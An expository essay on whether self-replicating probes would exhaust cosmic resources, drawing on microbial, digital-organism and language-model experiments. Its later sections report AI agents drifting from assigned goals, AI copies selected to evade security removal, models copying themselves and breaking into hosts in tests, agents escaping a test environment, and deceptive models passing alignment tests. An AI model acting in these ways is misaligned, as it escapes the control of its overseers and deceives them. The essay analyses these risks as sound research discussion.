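They point out that b can be negative here, so a type that harms its neighbours can also hold a frontier it reached by luck. For example, a greedy type with b = −0.5 and c = −0.1 gains a little by taking from those around it. An ordinary cell that strayed into its slice would grow at 0.5, against 0.6 for the greedy cells, and could not displace them. But the greedy edge would advance at only √0.6, or 77 percent of the ordinary speed, so the slices on either side would curve round and cut it off. The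 result therefore depends on having neighbours to the side. When Van Dyken and colleagues simulated an expansion along a single line, cooperators took over the front no more often than expected by chance, and less often as c increased.

This result counts against the simplest version of commons-burning, in which whichever copy grabs the most takes over the frontier. Copies that gain by taking from one another slow their whole group down, and a group that shares will overtake them. But the yeast cooperators' slices win because they turn sugar into more yeast faster than defectors do, not because they conserve sugar. A lineage of probes that pooled its metal to launch sooner would be cooperative in this sense, and could leave less behind than a lineage whose probes took metal from each other. A lineage that left fuel in the ground would gain this advantage only if restraint somehow made it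 spread faster.

*Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* reports on phage that spread across agar for 550 generations and evolved to attach to bacteria more slowly. Less sticky phage drifted farther before infecting a cell, so they cleared larger patches of bacteria and produced more virus per unit of area. The trait was favored because it carried the phage outward and let them use more of the resource, even though it looks like restraint. A probe that skipped poor stars to reach rich ones sooner would be comparable.

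### Mixing, and what travels with the front

The yeast effect requires offspring to land near their parents. Van Dyken and colleagues accept that it lasts only as long as the expansion does, and that it would disappear if individuals dispersed over very long distances, because the slices would never form. Hanson's seeds fly past many nearer stars before landing. They could still form slices if they travelled mostly outward, but not if seeds from distant parts of the frontier kept landing near each other.

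Datta, Korolev and colleagues (2013), in *Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, used yeast in separate populations linked by migration. Cooperators became more common at the front of the expansion and outran a wave of defectors invading from behind. Their advantage at the front is probably partly due to low density. Where cells are few, there is little shared sugar in the medium, and a cell that makes its own gets the first share. A probe would have a similar advantage only if it benefited privately from what it did for the group.

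Defectors and cooperators do not always separate. Korolev (2013) found in a theoretical study, *The Fate of Cooperation During Range Expansions*, that defectors that stay mixed with advancing cooperators can spread much faster than they could alone or by invading from behind. Greedy probes could travel with a cooperative fleet in the same way, using mines and launchers that others had built.

*Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes an experiment with a phage engineered to produce an enzyme that strips the protective coat from bacteria. Grown separately, the engineered phage multiplied more than an ordinary phage without the enzyme. When the two grew together, the ordinary phage used the enzyme without having to make it, and the engineered phage did worse.

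Cooperators in a shared culture can sometimes reduce this loss. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (Raj and Saini, 2024) describes an experiment in which yeast that made a sugar-releasing enzyme lived for about 200 generations with yeast that did not. The share of cooperators rose in every parallel line. The cooperators had gained duplications in parts of their genome, which probably let them keep more of the released sugar. This is similar to Hardin's remedy of private ownership, though it required no agreement between the strains.

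An advancing front of bacteria can also outrun its predators. Wiley argued on geometric grounds that probes could do the same. *Death and chemotaxis* describes *E. coli* swimming through a transparent gel containing T4 phage. When there were few phage, the bacterial front looked the same as it did with none. When there were many, the population collapsed, and then a less susceptible group re-established the front. More phage made the front form later but did not change its eventual speed.

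### Cane toads in Australia

People brought cane toads to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar-cane fields, and the toads have been spreading across tropical Australia since. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the invasion sped up from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year over 80 years. Toads at the front travel faster and farther than those in long-settled areas, and their offspring inherit the difference. That fourfold rise in speed averages less than 2 percent a year.

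An easier route ahead could also speed up an invasion, so it helps to study toads raised in captivity under the same conditions. *The accelerating anuran* used high-speed video to compare how toads from the two areas hop, and differences persisted in these captive-raised animals. Changes in the body have been less consistent. *It is lonely at the front* reports that leg length relative to body size, which is partly heritable, fell during much of the invasion and then rose again near the front. Long legs help a toad leap away from a predator but may not suit weeks of steady travel over rough ground.

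Frontier selection among toads includes a process called spatial sorting. The fastest toads of each generation reach the front, where their only available mates are other fast toads. Some of their offspring inherit useful traits from both parents and travel faster still. *Tumor Evolution in Space* explains that this can separate fast types from slow ones even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones. Laboratory experiments have confirmed that sorting makes dispersal evolve, but according to *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, field studies have mostly relied on less direct evidence.

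Sorting would also occur among probes, but probes as von Neumann described them have one parent, so two fast lineages could not combine their improvements by mating, as the toads do. Probes that exchanged useful designs by radio would have the same advantage as the toads, and perhaps a greater one, because a machine could copy an improvement from any number of others.

The toads are the best field evidence that travel speed evolves at the edge of an expanding population, but they do not show that the fastest travellers use up more of the resources around them.

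### Parasites in Tierra

Self-copying programs are closer to probes in one respect, because they carry a written description and reproduce by running it. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray released a program of 80 instructions into Tierra, a simulated computer he had built. The program measured its own length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself instruction by instruction and started the copy. Ray let random errors flip bits. When memory filled up, a routine he called the reaper killed programs, mostly the oldest, to make room.

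Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. The ancestor found its own end by searching for a marker, and a similar marker stood in front of its copying routine. A single flipped bit could make the two markers match. The program then treated the start of the copying routine as its own end and produced offspring without the routine. These parasites could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra let programs read and run each other's code but not overwrite it. They copied quickly because they were short, but they disappeared if their hosts did.

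Other programs evolved resistance, and some became hyper-parasites. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's code, that code made it copy the hyper-parasite instead of itself. Ray had programmed none of this behavior. Forgan, and Chen and colleagues, put predators into the equations of their models, but those in Tierra arose from a mistake about where a program ended.

Parasites arise easily in Tierra, however. Ray designed its instruction set so that altered programs would often still run, and he deliberately kept introducing errors. The parasites also depended on free access to their neighbours' code. Probes that could not operate one another's factories would be protected from this kind of parasitism, but they would also lose whatever they might have gained by helping one another.

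### Robustness and evolvability in Avida

Avida, a later system of the same kind, gives each program its own memory, so researchers can control how programs interact. The programs compete for space and processing time, and the user sets the mutation rate. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to test "survival of the flattest", the prediction that at high mutation rates a slow replicator that tolerates mutations can outcompete a faster but more fragile one. They started with 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other.

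In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. Wilke's team then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once the rate was high enough. The slower programs had evolved under frequent mutation, so more of their mutated offspring still worked.

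Avida researchers usually start from a program that a person wrote. To find out whether every replicator can evolve, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated 3 billion random programs and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could do the same. They ran each one ten times for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600. Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness. About 3 percent, or roughly five of the 170, did not, and LaBar and colleagues call these evolutionarily sterile, although a program can evolve without doubling its fitness.

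A second test rewarded programs for learning to perform logical operations. All 58 random replicators of 15 instructions acquired at least one such ability in at least one run of 10,000 generations. The handwritten program of the same length did so in only one of ten runs. A single program is weak evidence that human design resists evolution, especially since handwritten ancestors have evolved complex abilities in other Avida experiments. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), another study of random replicators, found two classes with different copying machinery. One class was better at evolving faster replication, and the other at acquiring new abilities. A probe designed to be bad at one kind of change might therefore still be good at the other.

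When the experimenters set the mutation rate to zero, the six replicators with eight instructions copied themselves perfectly, but none of the random replicators with 15 or 30 instructions did. Their own instructions changed the length of their offspring. Shielding a probe's stored description from radiation would not prevent this kind of error, because the copying procedure itself causes it, but comparing the finished copy with the original would reveal it.

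### Why mutation rates fall, and where they stop

Users of Avida can turn off copying errors, which no living organism can do. Mutation rates vary and are heritable, since genes code for the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the rate to zero, given that most mutations with any effect are harmful.

In an organism that reproduces without mating, a gene that makes copying less accurate is inherited along with the harmful mutations it causes. If each copy acquires U new harmful mutations on average, the lineage's long-run growth falls to about e^(−U) of what it would be with perfect copying. More accurate lineages therefore outgrow less accurate ones, but each further improvement in accuracy adds less growth. In this example, every tenfold improvement in accuracy reduces growth by 0.5 percent, an invented figure that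 represents the time and energy used for checking.

| Harmful mutations per copy | Growth gained by a tenfold cut | Worth a cost of 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.90% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.09% | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.009% | No |

Selection would lower the rate to one harmful mutation per thousand copies, but no further. Even if accurate copying had no drawbacks, selection could not push the rate to zero in a finite population, because chance outweighs any advantage much smaller than one divided by the population size. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Mating also weakens selection for accuracy, because it separates the gene for sloppy copying from the mutations it caused.

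Selection can also raise mutation rates for a time. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, three had evolved much higher rates by 10,000 generations, in some cases by about a hundredfold. Lineages that make more copying errors acquire useful mutations sooner, and the gene that causes the errors spreads along with those mutations. Another population became error-prone later, and its mutation rate partly fell again after adaptation had slowed.

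Copying digital text accurately takes far fewer resources than copying DNA accurately, so a probe's builders need not accept an error rate as high as that of bacteria. The danger would come from leaving the error rate to selection. If an error that erased an instruction to spare half of every asteroid sped up reproduction, selection would favor the probes that made it, and a tendency to copy inaccurately might spread with it. However, dropping an accurate check would save little by itself. If checking lengthened each hop by 0.01%, a line of probes that skipped it would gain only one hop over the 10,000 hops it takes to cross the galaxy.

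### Fewer copies, more foresight

Microbes adapt quickly partly because there are so many of them. Wiley estimates that filling the galaxy would take 100 billion replications, and a 100-millilitre bacterial culture can hold that many cells. *E. coli* makes about one mutation per thousand copies of its genome. At that rate, the expansion would produce 100 million mutations in total, and a lineage that crossed the galaxy in 10,000 hops would accumulate about ten. The culture grows to 100 billion cells in 37 doublings, so selection has far less time to act than it would over 10,000 hops.

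The experiments are therefore most relevant to slow expansions with many short hops. Cane toads took 80 years to quadruple their speed, and most of LaBar's replicators needed up to 1,000 generations to double their fitness.

Microbes also cannot plan. Prudent phage survived because the patches that rapacious phage took over tended to fail, and many rapacious phage had to die before restraint became common. Builders could give probes restraint from the start, including rules that no phage could follow, such as leaving every second moon untouched. But a greedy probe could also plan. Rapacious phage suffered because they used up their hosts before they could reach new ones. A probe that can measure its remaining fuel would launch its offspring before the fuel ran out, escaping the local collapse that favored restraint in the trays.

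## Self-copying language models and software

The programs in Tierra and Avida copy themselves without planning anything. A probe working alone for centuries would also have to plan. The closest existing machines to such a probe are language models, which learn to predict how a text continues. A model stores its knowledge in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a model connected to tools and allowed to pursue a goal over many steps. Small language models can now reproduce and evolve. Researchers have also measured whether larger ones keep to their goals and whether groups of them exhaust a shared resource.

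### A language model that carries its own description

An agent with access to the computer it runs on can copy the file that holds its weights. The copy is exact, so a lineage that reproduces only in this way cannot evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore built models that reproduce as von Neumann's machine does, from a description that is both run and copied.

The cycle begins when a surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, gives a model a fixed opening phrase. The model outputs a text, its description, which the box runs as a program. This program creates a new, untrained network and trains it to output the same text. The box then gives the new model the opening phrase, and the cycle repeats. A model picks each character at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, so a model that has memorized the description imperfectly makes occasional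 mistakes, which are the mutations. The box never inspects or alters a description, and it stops models from copying their parent's weight file, so offspring inherit everything through the description.

Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model made by Anthropic, wrote the ancestor. Its description is 1,791 one-byte characters long and builds a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed a single line for three generations and drew 20 offspring descriptions from each model. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies. The other 17 descriptions failed to produce a working model, because nearly every character was part of the program code. One error, for example, changed the name under which the program saved the new model, so the box could not find it. With a copy fidelity of about 72 percent and no harmless errors, a model must produce at least 1.4 offspring on average for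 its line to survive.

To find out whether offspring inherit mutations, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the models copy but the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had a garbled word in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring had the same garbled word, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

Other language models could write a working ancestor too. Given a description of what the box does, five of nine flagship models and two of seven mid-sized models with publicly available weights succeeded. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran on local computers did. The smallest successful model has 27 billion weights.

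### Selection for accurate copying

The first ancestor copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze started a population from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. The copier's description sets the network's size and training speed through 48 short lines of arithmetic. A mutation in one of these lines changes a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

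Each generation had 100 models, each with a computing budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. A model used part of this budget for its own training and the rest to produce offspring, at one trillion operations each. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Two mutations then spread through the population.

| Generation in which the mutation arose | Change | Trillion operations spent on training | Exact copies among offspring |
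|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the ancestor) | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| 2 | Wider network | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| 3 | Faster learning as well | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

The population nearly died out early, with only 7 to 12 working models in each of generations 1 to 3. By generation 16, average copy fidelity had reached 92 percent, and all 88 working models carried both mutations.

The wider network needed more resources to train and produced fewer offspring, but it spread because more of them worked. Kowald's model of failing probes left out this kind of selection. In Hintze's population, more accurate lineages replaced less accurate ones, even though nobody had instructed the models to copy accurately.

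In an earlier run, the less training a model used, the more likely Hintze was to choose it as a parent, whether or not its offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. This resembles evolutionary suicide, but the rule for choosing parents caused it. A probe that quickly built useless offspring would gain nothing at a frontier, because it would have no descendants there.

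### What happens to the parts that selection ignores

Hintze next gave models content unrelated to copying and followed single lines of descent for up to 300 generations. In each generation a few offspring competed, and the best one replaced its parent even if the parent was better.

One lineage carried a short story of 2,141 bytes in its comments. Selection favored copying accurately and with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Over the same period, the story lost its title and many of its words, and two deletions shortened it to 1,282 bytes. Another lineage carried 100 facts, written as questions and answers. Its ancestor could answer every question, but after 300 generations, 26 of the fact lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

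A third line carried the controller for a simple game, in which a player must catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. Selection in this line acted only on the score. The controller handled about 48 percent of the trials correctly at the start and all of them by generation 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. It improved this fast because the ancestor's program had a part that varied the controller and left the rest of the description alone. An error in generation 2 doubled the resources needed for copying, and it persisted because resource use didn't affect the score. In generation 97, a mutation damaged the part of the program that varied the controller.

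These rates are rough because they come from single lines, but they are measurements to compare with the theory that selection does not preserve an instruction with no effect on reproduction. The fact lines mutated at about 0.1 percent per generation, the rate assumed for the Eudaimonians' instruction to stop racing. At that rate, almost no lineage would keep a given line intact while crossing the galaxy in short hops. The story was even less likely to survive intact, because once part of it was lost, every later copy took fewer resources to make.

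### Mutation rates that fall to zero

The weights can also serve as the description. In another experiment, each model wrote a program that copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as its offspring. The offspring inherited the weights but not the written program. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each population had 100 models of 10,761 weights, and he selected for skill at the same block-catching game.

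Skill rose from 50 percent to an average of 57 to 60 percent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, which changed about one weight per copy, most populations died out. The copying program made up 70 percent of the text each model wrote, so mutations that altered the text usually broke the program.

Twelve populations at this rate survived because their models stopped mutating. In each population, a change in the weights made the models write two characters that turned the instruction to mutate into a comment, which the computer skipped. For 20 generations, every offspring had exactly the same weights as its parent. The change spread because a model that never mutates has no offspring with fatal mutations. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

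Selection also lowers mutation rates in bacteria, but only to a floor set by genetic drift and by the time and energy that accurate copying takes. Software has no such floor, so selection among language models that copy their own weights may lower their mutation rate to zero and end their evolution. This would protect a builder's goals only if they were still intact when mutation stopped. A lineage that had already become greedy would pass on its greed unchanged, as in Harris's model of locked copies.

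Selection for zero mutation was also unusually strong in this experiment, because so many mutations were fatal. Probes that already copied accurately would gain very little by switching mutation off.

### Teaching a child

The models in these experiments contained little information beyond their own descriptions. To test a model with general knowledge, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is among the smallest of its kind. This parent model generated a large body of text, and a child network that started with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions on it. The child also learned to output a description of the whole procedure.

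Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After about a billion tokens, most of the child's descriptions worked, and many were exact. Its knowledge lagged far behind, and after two billion tokens its scores on seven standard tests were about a third as far above random guessing as its parent's. This training took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. Giving a hundred children five times as much training each would take one such graphics card about four and a half years.

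The child agreed with its parent most on text like the parent's own output, and it tended to keep the facts on which the parent's confidence was highest. A goal that a machine rarely has a chance to act on might therefore be among the first things lost when it teaches a child. An instruction to stop racing when the last galaxy comes within reach is an extreme case, because no parent would ever have acted on it. However, Hintze did not test goals and measured only one generation of children.

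He concludes that tiny models can already evolve into narrow specialists with few resources, while large and capable ones cannot evolve in any of the ways he tested. He did not test a model that copies its weights exactly, trains the copy further, and passes on the training material too. Each descendant would inherit what its ancestors had learned, and the lineage's goals could change even though each weight file was copied without error.

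### Goal drift in long-running agents

An agent's behavior depends on its weights and on the text it works from, such as its instructions, its notes and the record of its earlier steps, so two agents with identical weights may pursue different goals. Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned goal during a task. The drift becomes goal mutation if later copies inherit it, for example through the record.

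Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift from its assigned goal when tasks were long and other goals competed for attention. The agents also became more likely to repeat patterns in their own record as it grew. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models. The agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while news and stakeholder messages press it to reduce emissions instead. No investment serves both aims. The drift score runs from 0, when all the money follows the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it goes against the goal.

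GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted from its assigned goal over 30 steps. All the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had newer models continue the record of a drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the drift and generally increased it. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

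Another of their tests resembles the plan of the Eudaimonians, who race first and pursue their real purpose later. The agent had instructions to minimize emissions until it passed a threshold, and then to maximize profit. Most newer models detected when to switch, though several did not switch completely. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini ran the first 32 steps and ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the old holdings.

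An agent's own past actions can also mislead it. In a third test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

The tests lasted a few dozen steps and used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to predict what a machine would do over centuries. An inherited record had a different effect in a simulated emergency room, where agents decided which patients to treat first. The results still show that a successor can inherit a changed goal through the record of earlier work, with no error in the weights. If probes handed their logbooks to their offspring, a check that compared only the description with the original would miss the changed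 goal. GPT-5.1's results suggest that some models can resist such a record, at least briefly.

### Groups of agents with a shared resource

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, also tests Hardin's pasture directly, using language-model agents that share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents, all running on the same model. Each month they privately choose how much to take, and they can then discuss what happened before the next month begins.

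*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the arithmetic. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. Whatever the agents leave doubles each month, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore each take 10 units a month, or 120 a year. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls from 100 to 40 and regrows to 80, then falls to 20 and regrows to 40. In the third month they take the last 40. Each agent ends up with 32 units, about a quarter of what it would have had over the year by taking 10 a month.

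*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study made the shared resource last, mainly because the rest could not work out the long-term consequences of what they took. It also reports that agents in a 2025 study did better when experimenters had them explicitly consider future consequences. So the typical failure was a lack of foresight, which may become less common as models improve.

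Later experiments separate this failure from others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares what agents take from a shared energy supply with what a single planner could sustain. It treats overuse as a failure of coordination only if the supply could have lasted, since a group can't be blamed for exhausting one that was bound to run out.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents fishing in a shared lake write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest setting, fishing alone cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing someone, but they almost never passed them. They no longer lacked the foresight to write a solution, but they were unwilling to sacrifice a member.

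These experiments leave out both causes of burning the commons. The agents don't reproduce, so greedy ones can't multiply, and they have no unclaimed lake to move to. The lake also refills. An agent with more foresight would take less from a lake it has to live beside, but a probe could use the same foresight to leave before the fuel ran out. Better GovSim scores would therefore be encouraging evidence about settled regions but weak evidence about Hanson's race.

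### The dispute over breeding and wild evolution

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. In the abstract, reproduced on the governance research website The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" evolution, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" evolution, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that under ecosystem conditions selfish copying reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as digital organisms.

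*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why the three researchers think breeding could turn into wild evolution. Farmers could breed cows for more milk without making them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system escape control. AI systems could also inherit what their predecessors learned and redesign themselves, so they might evolve much faster than animals. And because they share resources with people, an efficient self-copier would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This would be commons-burning on Earth rather than in a race to the stars. The researchers want people to keep complete central control of AI reproduction.

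They also warn that imperfect control selects for resistant copies, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In an invented example, each sweep by security software removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only 90 percent of evasive ones, and the survivors multiply at the same rate between sweeps. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies rises tenfold with each sweep, so evasive copies that start as one in a thousand make up half the population after three sweeps. The effect requires only that some copies are harder to remove and that their descendants inherit the difference.

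In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. In their view, evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent designers direct it, when changes come in large leaps and when separate lineages borrow from one another. All three are true of AI. They compare AI to a domesticated animal, because people can select AI systems for docility and obedience. They see no reason why such selection should produce selfish machines, but they do agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

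Müller and his co-authors objected that nobody controls the copying of models whose weights are public. Users, hobbyists and criminals select among the variants, and some prefer systems that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of villagers bred dogs and crops without a central plan. Many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere, and a harmful system bred by a criminal reflects the criminal's aims. This is a fair point about where selfish goals come from, but it is less reassuring about resources, because a program bred to seize computing power uses as much of it as one that evolved to do so.

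The two sides also interpret deception differently. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behavior, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a system failed catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of a thousand tasks would miss the fault 99.9 percent of the time. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits. He adds that a language model does not spread by deceiving anyone, so its apparent deception serves no interest of its own. In his earlier essay, he noted that developers retrain models that seem deceptive. This works when developers notice the deception, but if a deceptive model passes its tests and a company runs more copies of it as a result, deception has helped it reproduce, as in Harris's model.

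### Computer worms as a natural experiment

How soon any of this might happen depends partly on whether AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues report that, in tests, current systems have made working copies of themselves without being explicitly told to, and that some have broken into host computers to do it. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability but argue that it makes ecosystem evolution possible. Going by Hintze's results, exact copies of weights would not be enough for that. The copies would also have to pass on something that varies, such as notes, tools or further training.

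In a discussion with his readers, Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-copying software. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s, now among billions of machines, and have not taken over the internet, even though some are built to alter their own code. Defenders and attackers keep adapting to each other, and neither side wins for good. Boudry expects the same of any AI that escapes, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt it down.

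The experiment is good evidence that software able to copy itself does not automatically overrun its environment, but weaker evidence about software that evolves. Boudry and Friederich's own paper lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they reproduce without any source of mutation. When defenders block one, a person usually has to write the next. Decades of worms have therefore tested defenders against human programmers, but hardly at all against copies that adapt by themselves.

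Defenders also have advantages on Earth that they would lack at a frontier. Every computer has an owner who wants to use it and can call in a security company, while a star that the first probes have not yet reached has no owner or security company. The builders also cannot keep selecting for obedience once their probes are beyond reach. By Boudry and Friederich's account, probes that reproduced unsupervised would be dangerous, so the two camps disagree far more about today's AI than about self-replicating probes.

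Breeding might still have lasting effects. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred, and still have many of the bred traits. Boudry accepted the distinction and corrected his essay. Probes would likewise start with the goals their builders gave them. How long they kept those goals would depend on whether the goals helped or hindered reproduction, and on how often copies changed.

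### Observations that would favor each side

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five things to look for in any system of AI agents:

- Agents start new copies without a person's decision.
- Prompts, memories, tools or other changes persist from one copy to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some variants do better than others, for instance at earning money or avoiding removal.
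- The agents can reach outside resources, such as rented computers.

A reader of Boudry's later essay cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but it would be evidence of ecosystem evolution only if copies of the agents had kept reproducing and inheriting changes that helped them spread.

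The clearest support for Müller and colleagues would be a population of agents that survived for many generations outside anyone's control. Variants better at taking computing power or avoiding removal would have to become more common without anyone selecting for those traits. A laboratory experiment would also support them if people selected agents only for usefulness and the agents' descendants became steadily harder to shut down. That would mean breeding for ability had eroded control, as the three researchers predict.

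Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if escaped agents kept appearing and dying out, and later ones were no harder to remove than earlier ones. It would be stronger evidence if systems were bred for ability over many generations without becoming less obedient, provided the tests could detect hidden disobedience. Boudry cites a report that newer models already score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what people want. Müller and colleagues would reply that a deceptive system would pass such tests too.

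Either result could be misread if people were secretly rewriting the agents. Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memory, tools and added training. Investigators could use these records to tell whether a harmful change came from a programmer or arose during copying. Escaped agents would not keep them, so investigators would have to reconstruct the family tree from recovered copies, as virologists do with viruses.

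Small programs may provide the first real test. Hintze warns that it is already feasible to make a tiny replicator selected for exploiting a security weakness rather than for catching blocks. Unlike most worms, it could keep changing after its maker stopped working on it.

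## Engineering designs for exact copying

Hintze's models made copying mistakes because they wrote out their descriptions from memory. A probe could instead keep its description as a digital file and copy the file. Radiation can still flip a bit in the file, or a worn circuit can misread one, but engineers have known since the 1940s how to correct such errors. Their methods all store more bits than the message needs, so the damaged bits can be recovered from the undamaged ones.

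### Voting among stored copies

The simplest method is to store several copies of the description and set each bit by majority vote. Suppose the description has 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) and, when a probe writes its offspring's description, each bit in each stored copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With only one stored copy, the offspring's description would have about a million wrong bits.

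With three stored copies, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies are wrong at that position. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3p^2, or 3 × 10^-12. That leaves about three wrong bits in the whole description. With five copies, at least three must be wrong at the same position, and the chance is about 10p^3. With seven, it is about 35p^4. The last column of the table multiplies the result by the 100 billion replications that Wiley estimates for filling the galaxy.

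| Stored copies | Wrong bits per new probe | Wrong bits along one line of 10,000 hops | Wrong bits in 100 billion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10^10 | 10^17 |
| 3 | 3 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 5 | 10^-5 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 7 | 4 × 10^-11 | 4 × 10^-7 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^-16 | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 0.000013 |

Every extra pair of copies takes the same amount of storage but cuts errors by a factor of about 300,000, because one more unlikely failure has to happen at the same position. Five copies protect one probe about as well as nine protect the entire expansion, so making 100 billion times as many probes requires less than twice the storage in each probe.

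The probe has to vote often and write the result back to all its copies. If a lineage voted only once in 1,000 generations, each stored copy would by then have about one wrong bit in a thousand. A vote among three copies would then leave three million wrong bits, whereas voting every generation would have left a total of 3,000. The probe also has to vote often during a long flight, because radiation keeps damaging its memory.

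### Parity, Hamming and Reed-Solomon codes

Voting among three copies triples the storage, whereas a parity bit adds only one bit to each block, chosen so that the number of 1s in the block is even. If one bit flips, the number becomes odd, so the machine can detect that the block is damaged, though not where. It can then read the block again from the parent's description. If two bits in the same block flip, the number is even again and the machine doesn't detect the damage.

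In 1950, the mathematician Richard Hamming published a way to locate the damage. His (7,4) code stores four information bits in a block of seven, with parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The message 1011 becomes 0110011. If position 5 flips, the block reads 0110111, and the first and third checks fail. Those checks belong to parity bits 1 and 4, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the machine flips position 5 back. If two bits are wrong, the sum gives a third position, and the machine adds another error by flipping the correct bit there.

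Reed-Solomon codes, from 1960, can repair many errors in one block. They work by recording more points on a curve than are needed to determine it. Two points determine a straight line, for example, so if five are recorded and one is wrong, the other four still show where the line runs. Reed-Solomon codes use more complicated curves and a finite arithmetic in which every value fits into eight bits.

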